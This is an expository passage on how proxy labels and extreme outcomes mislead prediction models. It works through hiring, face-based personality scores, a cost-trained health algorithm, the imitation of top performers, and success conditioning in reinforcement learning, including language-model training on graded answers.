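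The missing detail matters because a majority of men in the file would not be enough to produce a penalty for women. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 20% of each. A model trained on hiring would predict a 0.20 probability of being hired for both groups, with less certainty for the women. A model that scored women lower either had a label on which men had done better or rewarded résumés for resembling typical past ones. Men could have done better because of past selectors' preferences or unequal opportunities. A model that rewarded resemblance had no measure of success. Dastin's report fits both explanations.

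Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Dastin's sources said that Amazon closed the project when the results were almost random. They also said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

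### Faces and careers

Researchers have since found that a photograph can predict part of a person's career. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers about 96,000 people with an MBA from an American business school. The researchers used software to estimate each person's "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from their LinkedIn photograph.

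The study scored the graduates' personalities with another team's software instead of a personality test. That team had trained neural networks on photographs of volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, 128,453 of them in the latest version. In tests on volunteers, the score from the photograph correlated with the questionnaire at between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on the trait. (People's descriptions of themselves correlate with their colleagues' descriptions of them at 0.30 to 0.41.) A March 2025 draft by Guenzel and colleagues gives the results in detail. The table compares the fifth of graduates whose combination of traits was most "desirable" with the fifth whose combination was least "desirable".

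| Difference between top and bottom fifth | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of business school | 7.3% better | 17.3% better |
| Pay in first job, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Pay in first job, also allowing for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photograph | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
| Growth in pay over five years | 2.2% higher | 2.4% higher |
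| Time spent at first employer | 20% longer | 37% longer |

For comparison, after the same adjustments, the gap in first pay between White and Black graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The photograph scores were almost unrelated to grades and test results. They left nearly all the variation in people's careers unexplained, as do grades and school rank.

"Desirable" here means whatever mix of the five traits best predicted the outcome in question, so the top fifth was bound to do better and only the size of the gap is informative. The pay figures are estimates that Revelio Labs, a data company, made from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows which jobs people got and how long they stayed, but does not measure how well they worked.

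One interpretation is that faces reveal traits useful at work. Guenzel and colleagues cite research suggesting that genes and early exposure to hormones affect both the face and the personality. The photograph scores also give results somewhat like those from questionnaires. Men whose photographs scored higher on conscientiousness and extraversion tended to earn more, and older studies had linked the same two traits to better job performance. In the 2026 version, people earned more when their estimated traits suited their occupation, as one would expect if the traits helped them do the work.

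Alternatively, admissions officers and employers may reward certain faces. *When Does Beauty Pay?*, a separate study of careers after an MBA, found that attractive graduates had an advantage that built up over a decade and was larger in management than in technical jobs. Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness, but a face can look trustworthy or commanding without being attractive. In the software's tests, the best correlation between photograph and questionnaire scores was 0.36, so they share only about 13% of their variance (0.36²). The rest of the photograph score reflects something else about the picture, possibly something that interviewers also respond to. Higher pay for people who suit their occupation also fits this explanation, if employers have an idea of what a salesman should look like.

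Pay growth offers a little evidence for the first reading. Race and attractiveness predicted starting pay but not how fast it grew, whereas the photograph traits predicted both. An advantage based purely on first impressions should fade as employers get to know someone. But managers keep seeing a person's face for as long as they work together. Conscientiousness also predicted faster growth for men but slower growth for women. Guenzel and colleagues note that conscientious-looking women started on higher pay, which may explain their slower growth.

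Both readings can also be true of the same person. Psychologists have found that people expect adults with babyish faces to be warm and submissive, and that those adults often become more agreeable as a result. Their agreeableness is real, but other people's reactions to their faces helped produce it, much as the leadership course helped produce the high-flyers. Guenzel and colleagues leave the question of mechanism to other researchers. Career records alone can't separate the two readings, so researchers would need tests that vary the face while holding the person's work constant.

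They also say they are not recommending the method for hiring. They call it statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change. A firm could adjust such a system to select equally from every race and sex, but it would still reject some white men, for example, because their faces resemble those of people with less desirable personalities. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, because the change wouldn't show in a photograph.

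## Why better prediction of the label can mean worse selection

If the promotion label partly reflects opportunity, adding information about applicants to a screening model can improve its predictions and make the firm's choices worse. To improve a model that predicts promotions badly, a developer adds a feature, tests the model on employees left out of training, and keeps the feature if the predictions come closer to the record. A feature that reveals who will get opportunities can improve the predictions just as much as one that reveals ability.

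### A feature that helps and harms

Suppose that three things affect how people get on at a firm. T is the ability that shows on a résumé, Z is the opportunity the firm will give them, and e is everything else about how well they will work, which nobody can see in advance. The three are independent, and each has an average of zero and a variance of 1. Merit leaves opportunity out, but the label includes it:

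Y\* = T + e  
Y = T + Z + e

Employers can often guess Z from an application, for example from the name of a school whose graduates tend to find sponsors. For simplicity, we assume the résumé reveals Z exactly.

A model that uses only T scores each applicant by T, which correlates with the label at 1/√3 = 0.58 and with merit at 1/√2 = 0.71. A model that uses both features scores each applicant by T + Z, which correlates with the label at 2/(√2 × √3) = 0.82 and with merit at 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.50. The table also shows what happens if all three quantities follow a bell curve and the firm hires the top tenth of applicants.

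| Features used | Correlation with label | Correlation with merit | Average label of those hired | Average merit of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| T and Z | 0.82 | 0.50 | 2.48 | 1.24 |

The second model ranks an applicant with T = 0.5 and Z = 1.5 above one with T = 1.5 and Z = 0, although the second applicant is more able. Following up the new recruits wouldn't expose the mistake, because they go on to get the opportunities the model predicted and end up with better records than the people the first model would have hired.

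Including Z does no harm if Z predicts merit strongly enough. Suppose merit is T + bZ + e and the label is unchanged. Adding Z then improves the ranking only if b is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With b = 0.2, people with more opportunity are slightly better at the work, but the firm should still leave Z out because the model gives Z the weight it has in the label, which is five times the weight it has in merit.

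### The general result

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when an extra feature helps. Write f̂(X) for the best prediction of the label from the features X, and f̂(X, Z) for the best prediction once the developer adds Z. Let G be the amount by which Z reduces the average squared error on the label. The change in the average squared error on the target is then

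E[(f̂(X, Z) − Y\*)²] − E[(f̂(X) − Y\*)²] = G − 2 E[Cov(f̂(X, Z), Y\* | X)]

A positive result means that the larger model is worse. G, the improvement on the label, is never negative, so the new feature reduces the error on the target only if the covariance between the new scores and the target, among people who have the same X, is greater than half of G. In the example with b = 0, adding Z cuts the error on the label from 2 to 1, so G = 1. The covariance is zero, so the error on merit rises by G, from 1 to 2.

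A simpler rule follows for models whose predictions are linear in Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is unrelated to the target or goes with a higher label but a lower target (or the reverse). Leaving Z out can also be right when neither condition holds, as the case of b = 0.2 shows.

The usual advice to use all the available data holds in one case, when the label equals the target plus noise unrelated to any of the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in a supplement that an extra feature then never makes predictions of the target worse on average. Random error in supervisors' ratings might come close to meeting this condition, but unequal opportunity doesn't if it is correlated with any of the features.

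A feature can easily raise the expected label while lowering the expected target. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the available data record arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less and is less likely to offend in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise that person's risk score when it should lower it. In a simple version where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and the other links all have a strength of 0.4, the formulas in the supplement give a covariance, among people with the same record, of +0.31 between neighbourhood and future arrests and −0.06 between neighbourhood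 and future offending.

If two salespeople sold equal amounts last year and one had a richer territory, the other is probably the better seller. But a rich territory is more likely than good luck to carry over to the next year, so a model trained to predict next year's sales would favour the one with the richer territory.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used a person's age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so the researchers simulated the offending. They varied the assumed link between arrest in a heavily policed district and future offending among people with the same age and number of past arrests. The smaller model predicted offending better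 when the link was negative, and the larger model did better once the link was positive enough. A developer can't tell from arrest data which assumption is right, and so has to form a view of how the data came about, which is the kind of causal question that prediction supposedly lets people avoid.

### A health score trained on cost

In health care, researchers have been able to compare the label with something much closer to the target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

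The score's label was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

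Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5%, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across groups.

It was not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measurements from clinics and laboratories gave the same picture. At equal scores, Black patients had worse high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. With R for the score,

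E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, White]  
E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, White]

Both can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Access to care is therefore a confounder, as sponsorship was in the hiring example.

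To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained score should not be expected to raise the share as much, because it has to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual illnesses.

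The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, without race, each on a different label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table covers the 3% of patients it ranked highest among those left out of training.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
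|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, so comparing their accuracy could not show which model to use until someone decided which outcome mattered. The differences in accuracy were modest. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions reduced the selected group's share of costs by 4.4 percentage points and raised its share of illness by 4.3 points, but it almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group.

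The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it replaced the label with an index of predicted health and cost, keeping the same features and training process, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

There was a case for using cost as the original label, since the programme exists partly to save money and the most expensive patients might be the ones it can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, though they add that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies and increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital with limited places wants to know how much each patient would benefit, so illness is also a proxy, used on the assumption that the sickest would benefit most. The study shows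 that cost understated Black patients' illness, but it doesn't test whether a count of chronic conditions is the best guide to benefit.

A developer who has only the cost label may still select better by leaving out some predictors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using the public version of this dataset, which consists of artificial records that resemble the real ones. One model used all 150 predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race and age. The researchers then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with fewer predictors found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because they reflect access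 to care, much as Z reflects opportunity.

### Why the usual checks miss it

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this mechanism as distinct from other forms of algorithmic bias and "harder to detect". In the health study, an auditor who checked the score's accuracy would have found that it predicted cost well, and one who checked its calibration would have found that Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. The model did not use race as a feature. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (52nd percentile against 50th) and higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540), so someone looking for discrimination against them might have stopped there. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, and their scores were too low for how ill they were.

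Even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low. The researchers saw the error only when they compared the scores with a second outcome, which developers often don't have. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same hidden fault in algorithms applied to human behaviour more generally, which often "predict one thing while hoping for another".

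### How people choose what to predict

The interviews described earlier suggested that developers do not reliably prefer relevant labels to convenient ones, which makes label choice matter more. Several data scientists were stricter about accuracy than about validity. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested this preference in an experiment with 48 students from science and technology courses. All had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had used it on a real problem.

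The participants played data scientists at a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task they had to find students with mental health problems to offer them therapy, and in the other, students whose academic performance was falling. Nobody had recorded either target. For each task, participants had ten yes/no survey items, such as "frequently feel worried about mental health" or "frequently washing hands", and could use one item or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. Software trained a model on any label they tried and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model found. The researchers had arranged the items so that the more relevant ones tended to be harder to predict.

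Each participant did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each, and 24 people used each of the four versions. One version gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the possible labels by relevance, by sensitivity, or by both. The version that used both put first the labels that no alternative beat on both measures. A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of the label with that of the goal. Its scores agreed with people's judgments about as well as people agreed with each other.

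Participants who had no recommendations, or who saw labels ranked by sensitivity, chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen by people who saw the combined ranking. Relevance was lower by 1.16 and 1.34 standard deviations respectively. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant labels and then drift towards ones with higher sensitivity as the results came in. They don't seem to have noticed, since participants described their final choice as moderately relevant whichever version they had used.

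Showing a relevance score reduced the bias, whether the software ranked labels by relevance alone or by both measures. Part of this result is circular, because the researchers judged the final choices with the same score these participants had seen. When they used participants' own comparisons of the labels instead, the ranking by sensitivity still led to less relevant choices than the other two rankings. The difference between the combined ranking and no recommendations fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). So the evidence that ranking by sensitivity worsens people's choices is stronger than the evidence that a relevance score improves them compared with no recommendations.

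Giving up some relevance is sometimes the right choice. Doctors would like to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, twelve hours ahead, but a reliable warning three hours ahead may save more patients than an unreliable one at twelve. Experienced professionals might also be less tempted by a high score than students in an experiment lasting about an hour. But professionals might do worse if clients or deadlines put them under pressure to show a working model, since students in an experiment don't face that pressure.

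### Compared with human judgment

A defender of these systems could accept all this and still reply that the alternative is a tired recruiter or a busy doctor. In the example with T and Z, the worse model correlates with merit at 0.50. It would choose better than an interviewer whose impressions correlate with merit at 0.30, even though it rewards people for their opportunities.

The health study offers some support for this. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who joined the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other rules would have selected for the same number of places.

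| Rule for filling the places | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar original scores | 4.4% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Even with its flawed label, the cost-trained rule would have selected patients with 4.7% of all chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients actually enrolled. Actual enrolment also captured no more illness than a random draw among patients with similar scores would have. However, the original score had helped determine which patients the doctors considered. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, and doctors may have known things about a patient's likely benefit that a count of conditions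 leaves out.

Even taken at face value, these figures don't justify using cost as the label. The rule trained on health used the same kind of data and selected patients with more illness than either the cost-trained rule or human judgment did. A rule trained on a bad label can beat human judgment and still do much worse than one trained on another label the developer could have chosen.

To settle the matter for hiring, a firm would need to have recruiters and the model choose separately from the same applicants, with the same number of places and without seeing each other's choices. It would then have to judge the results by merit, since judging them by promotions would favour the model trained to predict promotions. Applicants whom both selectors choose make no difference to the comparison. If each selects n people and k of its choices are people the other left out, the difference in average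 merit is

(k/n) × (average merit of those only the model chose − average merit of those only the recruiters chose)

If the model and the recruiters each chose 100 people and agreed on 60, the firm would hire all 140 and give them ordinary support. Assessors who don't know who chose whom would then grade the work of the 80 people chosen by only one side. The trial should also include a third selector, such as the same model without Z or with a better label. In the example, dropping Z raises the model's correlation with merit from 0.50 to 0.71. Comparing only the original model with the recruiters would not reveal that gain.

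## Luck and the imitation of extreme success

Pure luck, such as a lottery for half of all promotions, does little harm to a model that learns from averages, because it doesn't change the order of the applicants. Luck does more harm when a firm learns only from its most extreme results, for instance by training a model to recognise the few people who became stars. Reaching the very top usually takes some luck, so people whose results depend more on luck will be over-represented there, even if they are worse at the work.

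### Regression to the mean

Suppose a worker's result for the year is merit plus luck, Y = Y\* + ε. Both follow a bell curve, and luck averages zero and has nothing to do with merit. The expected merit of someone with the result y is then

E[Y\* | Y = y] = μ + ρ(y − μ), with ρ = Var(Y\*) / (Var(Y\*) + Var(ε))

Here μ is the average for all workers and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from merit. If merit and luck vary equally, ρ is one half. In a firm where the average result is 50, workers who score 80 then have an expected merit of 65 and, with fresh luck, will average 65 the next year. This is regression to the mean. A record year is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky, so results fall even though the workers haven't become lazy or lost any skill. Ratings also regress to the mean. Two supervisors' ratings correlate at about 0.65, so if one supervisor rates workers two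 standard deviations above average, the other will rate them about 1.3 above, on average.

An employer who forgets this will expect too much of its stars. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* (Denrell and Liu, 2021) cites research showing that professional sports teams pay too much for players whose form doesn't last. But under these assumptions the star is still the best choice, since a colleague who scored 70 has an expected merit of only 60. The monotone likelihood ratio condition guarantees this. It requires that, for any two levels of merit, a higher result is always stronger evidence for the higher level. The condition holds when luck follows the same bell curve for everyone, but it can fail when luck varies more for some people than for others.

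### When the best results come from weaker workers

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 workers. For 900 of them, results have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5. For the other 100, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, perhaps because each of these workers depends on a few large clients instead of many small ones. Merit here means a worker's long-run average result, which is the same for everyone within a group, so the 900 steady workers are better than the 100 volatile ones. The table shows how many workers from each group the firm can expect in each range of results.

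| Result | Steady workers | Volatile workers | Share who are steady | Average merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 60 | 307 | 12 | 96% | 54.8 |
| 60 to 65 | 122 | 9 | 93% | 54.6 |
| 65 to 70 | 19 | 7 | 74% | 53.7 |
| 70 to 75 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 21% | 51.1 |
| 75 to 80 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 1% | 50.1 |
| Above 80 | 0.0003 | 2.3 | under 0.1% | 50.0 |

To score 80, a steady worker would have to land five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries, while a volatile worker needs to land only two above. Nearly everyone above 80 is therefore volatile, while about 93% of those between 60 and 65 are steady. A manager who wants to copy good practice would do better to study people in the low sixties than the top scorers.

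A model trained on these results can go wrong even though it sees all 1,000 workers. Suppose the résumé reveals which group a person belongs to, and the label is 1 for everyone who scored above some threshold t. The two groups pass at the same rate when

(t − 55)/5 = (t − 50)/15

which gives t = 57.5. With a lower threshold, the model ranks steady applicants first, as it should. With a higher one, it ranks volatile applicants first. At a threshold of 70, which about ten people pass, the rates are 9.1% for volatile workers and 0.13% for steady ones, so the model scores volatile applicants almost 70 times higher. A model trained to predict the result itself would make no such mistake, because it would learn the averages of 55 and 50. The firm created the error when it turned a number into a star label.

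In 2012, the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made the general argument in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In one of their models, success breeds further success, more strongly in some settings than in others, and the person judging a performer doesn't know which setting applied. Denrell and Liu explain in their later paper that an extreme result, such as a very high market share, then suggests that the feedback was strong. That makes the result a poor guide to quality. The performers just below the top have the highest expected ability, because they are less likely to owe their position to an early lead amplified by feedback.

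*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an older model by James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of firms grows, the winner is more likely to be the one with the most variable results, almost regardless of its average result. Weak firms then have a reason to gamble, since they could not finish first any other way.

Unequal variability isn't the only route to this result. In *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017), every firm draws its luck from the same distribution, but the distribution has a long tail, meaning that enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible. Half the firms have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. If luck follows the long-tailed distribution in their simulations (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the odds that a firm with performance y is skilled are

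(1 + y²) / (1 + (y − 1)²)

A performance of 2 implies a 71% chance that the firm is skilled. At 10 the chance is only 55%, and at 100 it is about 50%, no better than knowing nothing. If luck followed a bell curve, the chance would be 82% at 2 and above 99.9% at 10.

Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry of 50 such firms in which newcomers replaced the worst-performing tenth each period. When each firm kept the luck it started with, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. When firms drew new luck every period, the share kept rising, even with the long tail. For an employer, then, meeting a modest target in each of five years, with different clients each time, is better evidence of merit than one spectacular year or five good years in the same rich territory.

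Help from others can also make average ability dip in the middle of the range of success. Suppose every worker's record starts at 20 points, ability adds 20, and a sponsor adds 30. Less able workers end up with 20 points without a sponsor and 50 with one, and able workers with 40 and 70. Someone with 50 points is therefore less able than someone with 40. Denrell and Liu found a pattern like this among action and adventure films. Average viewer ratings rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again. These films divided roughly into those that opened in many cinemas and those that opened in few. Dramas, which open in fewer cinemas, showed no dip.

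It is harder to say how often the top performers are worse than the next tier in practice. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had reached the Top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average, and acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. This evidence is fairly persuasive because fame should have given the bigger stars' next singles an advantage.

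Studies disagree about whether ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared Swedish men's wages with their scores on ability tests they had taken as military conscripts. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year and then levelled off (Fortune, 2023), and the top 1% of earners scored slightly below the group just beneath them. A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, finds that the link between ability and earnings instead becomes steeper near the top. The conscript tests measure only part of what makes someone good at a highly paid job.

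Some firms can benefit from variability. A record company or a venture capital fund may make nearly all its money from a few hits and lose little on each failure. If only results above 80 were worth anything to the firm in the example, it should hire the volatile workers. The star label misleads firms that need good results from most of the people they choose.

### Imitating attempts that succeeded

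AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, can learn from extreme success in much the same way. In success conditioning, a developer lets an agent make many attempts at a task, keeps the attempts that succeeded, and trains the agent to imitate the actions in them. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If π₀ is the old policy and R = 1 marks a successful attempt, the new policy is

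π₊(a | s) = P(action a | state s, R = 1) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average chance of success from that state. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the technique goes by many names. Developers of language models use it when they sample many answers, keep the good ones and train on those. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, learns which actions accompanied each level of return (the total reward for an attempt), and its user requests a high return.

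An attempt can succeed because of something the agent didn't control. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling game that has three actions. The agent in the training data took each action a third of the time. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but never earns exactly 1.

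Suppose the data contain 600 attempts, 200 for each action. An agent that a user asks for a return of 1 looks to the attempts that earned 1, which are all 200 of the safe ones and 100 of the gambles. It therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More attempts would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. In the attempts it imitates, the gamble never loses.

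Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if the goal is independent of luck in the environment. This means that once you know the agent's actions, learning that it reached the goal gives you no more information about how the environment responded. The average return of everyone who acted in the same way meets this condition, but a return of 1 does not, because you can infer from it that any gamble paid off.

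Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each attempt's own return with such an average. A neural network first sorts the attempts into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help predict the environment's responses. A model then estimates the average return in each cluster, and the agent learns which actions go with which average. In the gambling game, each cluster could contain the attempts that used one action. The average for gambling would then include the losses as well as the wins, and an agent asked for an average of 1 would take the safe action.

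The researchers tested ESPER on this game and two harder ones. In the first, Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of being unable to play in the rightmost column, and some of the training data came from a player who always put pieces there, hoping the opponent could not block them. The second was a version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-Learning, an established alternative, makes deliberately pessimistic estimates of each action's value instead of imitating successes.

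| Task | Imitation based on each attempt's return | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text says that the ordinary imitator never averaged more than 0.2 in Connect Four, equivalent to winning 60% of games, but its table gives 0.8. ESPER did better than either figure. In 2048, the ordinary imitator did no better with 5 million frames of play than with 250,000, while ESPER came closer to the requested returns.

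ESPER depends on a good model of how the environment behaves, and its two-sided training can be unstable. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, add that it doesn't allow for randomness in the rewards themselves and can blend two quite different strategies that happen to have the same average. Their own method imitates attempts according to a learned summary of what happened later, and they train that summary to carry no information about rewards or events the agent didn't control. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, express the same idea as a sum:

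return = average return + effect of the agent's actions + effect of chance

Success can be divided into parts that include skill and luck. A lottery winner's skill part is zero, because any other numbers would have had the same expected prize.

### When a proxy for success helps and when it harms

Luck alone doesn't make imitation harmful. Russo proves that exact success conditioning on the true goal can never make a policy worse, even in a very random environment. In a task with a single decision, the proof takes two lines. The new success rate is the average of Q under the new policy,

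V₊ = Σₐ π₀(a) × (Q(a)/V) × Q(a) = E[Q²]/V

and the relative improvement is therefore

V₊/V − 1 = (E[Q²] − V²)/V² = Var(Q)/V²

A variance can't be negative, so the improvement can't be either. Russo calls the right-hand side the action-influence, I. It is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean, both weighted by how often the old policy takes each action. It therefore measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. In tasks with many steps, the improvement is at least this large.

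The guarantee does not cover how fast the policy improves. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy picks them equally often, one round of imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. The proof also assumes that the agent learns the new policy exactly, which no finite dataset can ensure.

"The true goal" needs care when attempts earn points instead of simply succeeding or failing. Russo's solution is to scale returns to between 0 and 1 and treat each return as a probability of success, so an attempt that earned 0.1 counts as a success one time in ten. The success rate then equals the average return. Any other definition, such as "earned exactly 1" or "finished in the top tenth", is a proxy. Write A for an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's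 average. With a tilde for the same quantities under the proxy, Russo's result is

gain from the proxy / gain from the true goal = √(Ĩ/I) × Corr(A, Ã)

Both gains measure progress towards the true goal when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones. The square root shows how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions than the true goal does, and the correlation shows whether the two favour the same actions.

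An example from Yang and colleagues illustrates the formula. One action always returns 10, and another returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. If the old policy picks each action half the time, it averages 5.5. The table gives the calculation for three definitions of success.

| What counts as success | How often the new policy gambles | Average return | Action-influence | Correlation of advantages | Gain relative to the true goal |
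|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal (chance equal to return/100) | 9% | 9.18 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| A return of 10 or more | 1% | 9.91 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.20 |
| A return of 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 | −1.22 |

The proxy in the middle row beats the true goal because the safe action always passes the bar and the gamble almost never does. Raising the bar to 100 increases the action-influence further, but then only the gamble can pass. After training, the agent earns less than a fifth of what it earned before. By comparison, Paster's gambler failed to find the best policy but still did better than the policy in its data.

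With two actions, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Russo gives a more gradual example with 100 options, called "arms". One arm has an average return of 0.9, and its returns vary little. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns cluster near 0 and 1. The old policy picks every arm equally often and averages 0.504.

If all 99 ordinary arms had the middle one of the shapes Russo uses, conditioning on the true goal would raise the average only to 0.507, because the special arm, which averages 0.9, succeeds less than twice as often as an ordinary arm, which averages 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes 92% of the time and an ordinary arm 30%, so conditioning favours the special arm more and the average reaches 0.512, a gain 2.6 times as large. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time, since its returns cluster around 0.9, while an ordinary arm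 passes 6.4% of the time, so the average falls to 0.501, below its starting value. Conditioning begins to lower the average at a threshold of about 0.97, just as the star label began to favour volatile workers at 57.5.

A developer who has every return can avoid this by checking the average return for each action, but an employer whose files record only who became a star has discarded the data needed for this check.

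### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Language models are a special case because writing text involves no luck from the environment. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and adding the same token to the same text always produces the same result. A model that repeats a successful answer token by token therefore gets the same answer, whereas a robot that copies a successful attempt may slip where the original didn't. Russo shows that imitation in settings without this kind of luck leads to the same states as the successful attempts did. This applies only to a model working alone, since luck affects the outcome again once the model converses with people or acts in an environment that responds unpredictably.

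The grader can also be wrong. Much recent training of language models in mathematics and programming uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Russo proves that basic reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards is success conditioning in small steps, with new attempts at each step, so the same concern applies. The usual grader for mathematics compares only the final answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the target is valid reasoning.

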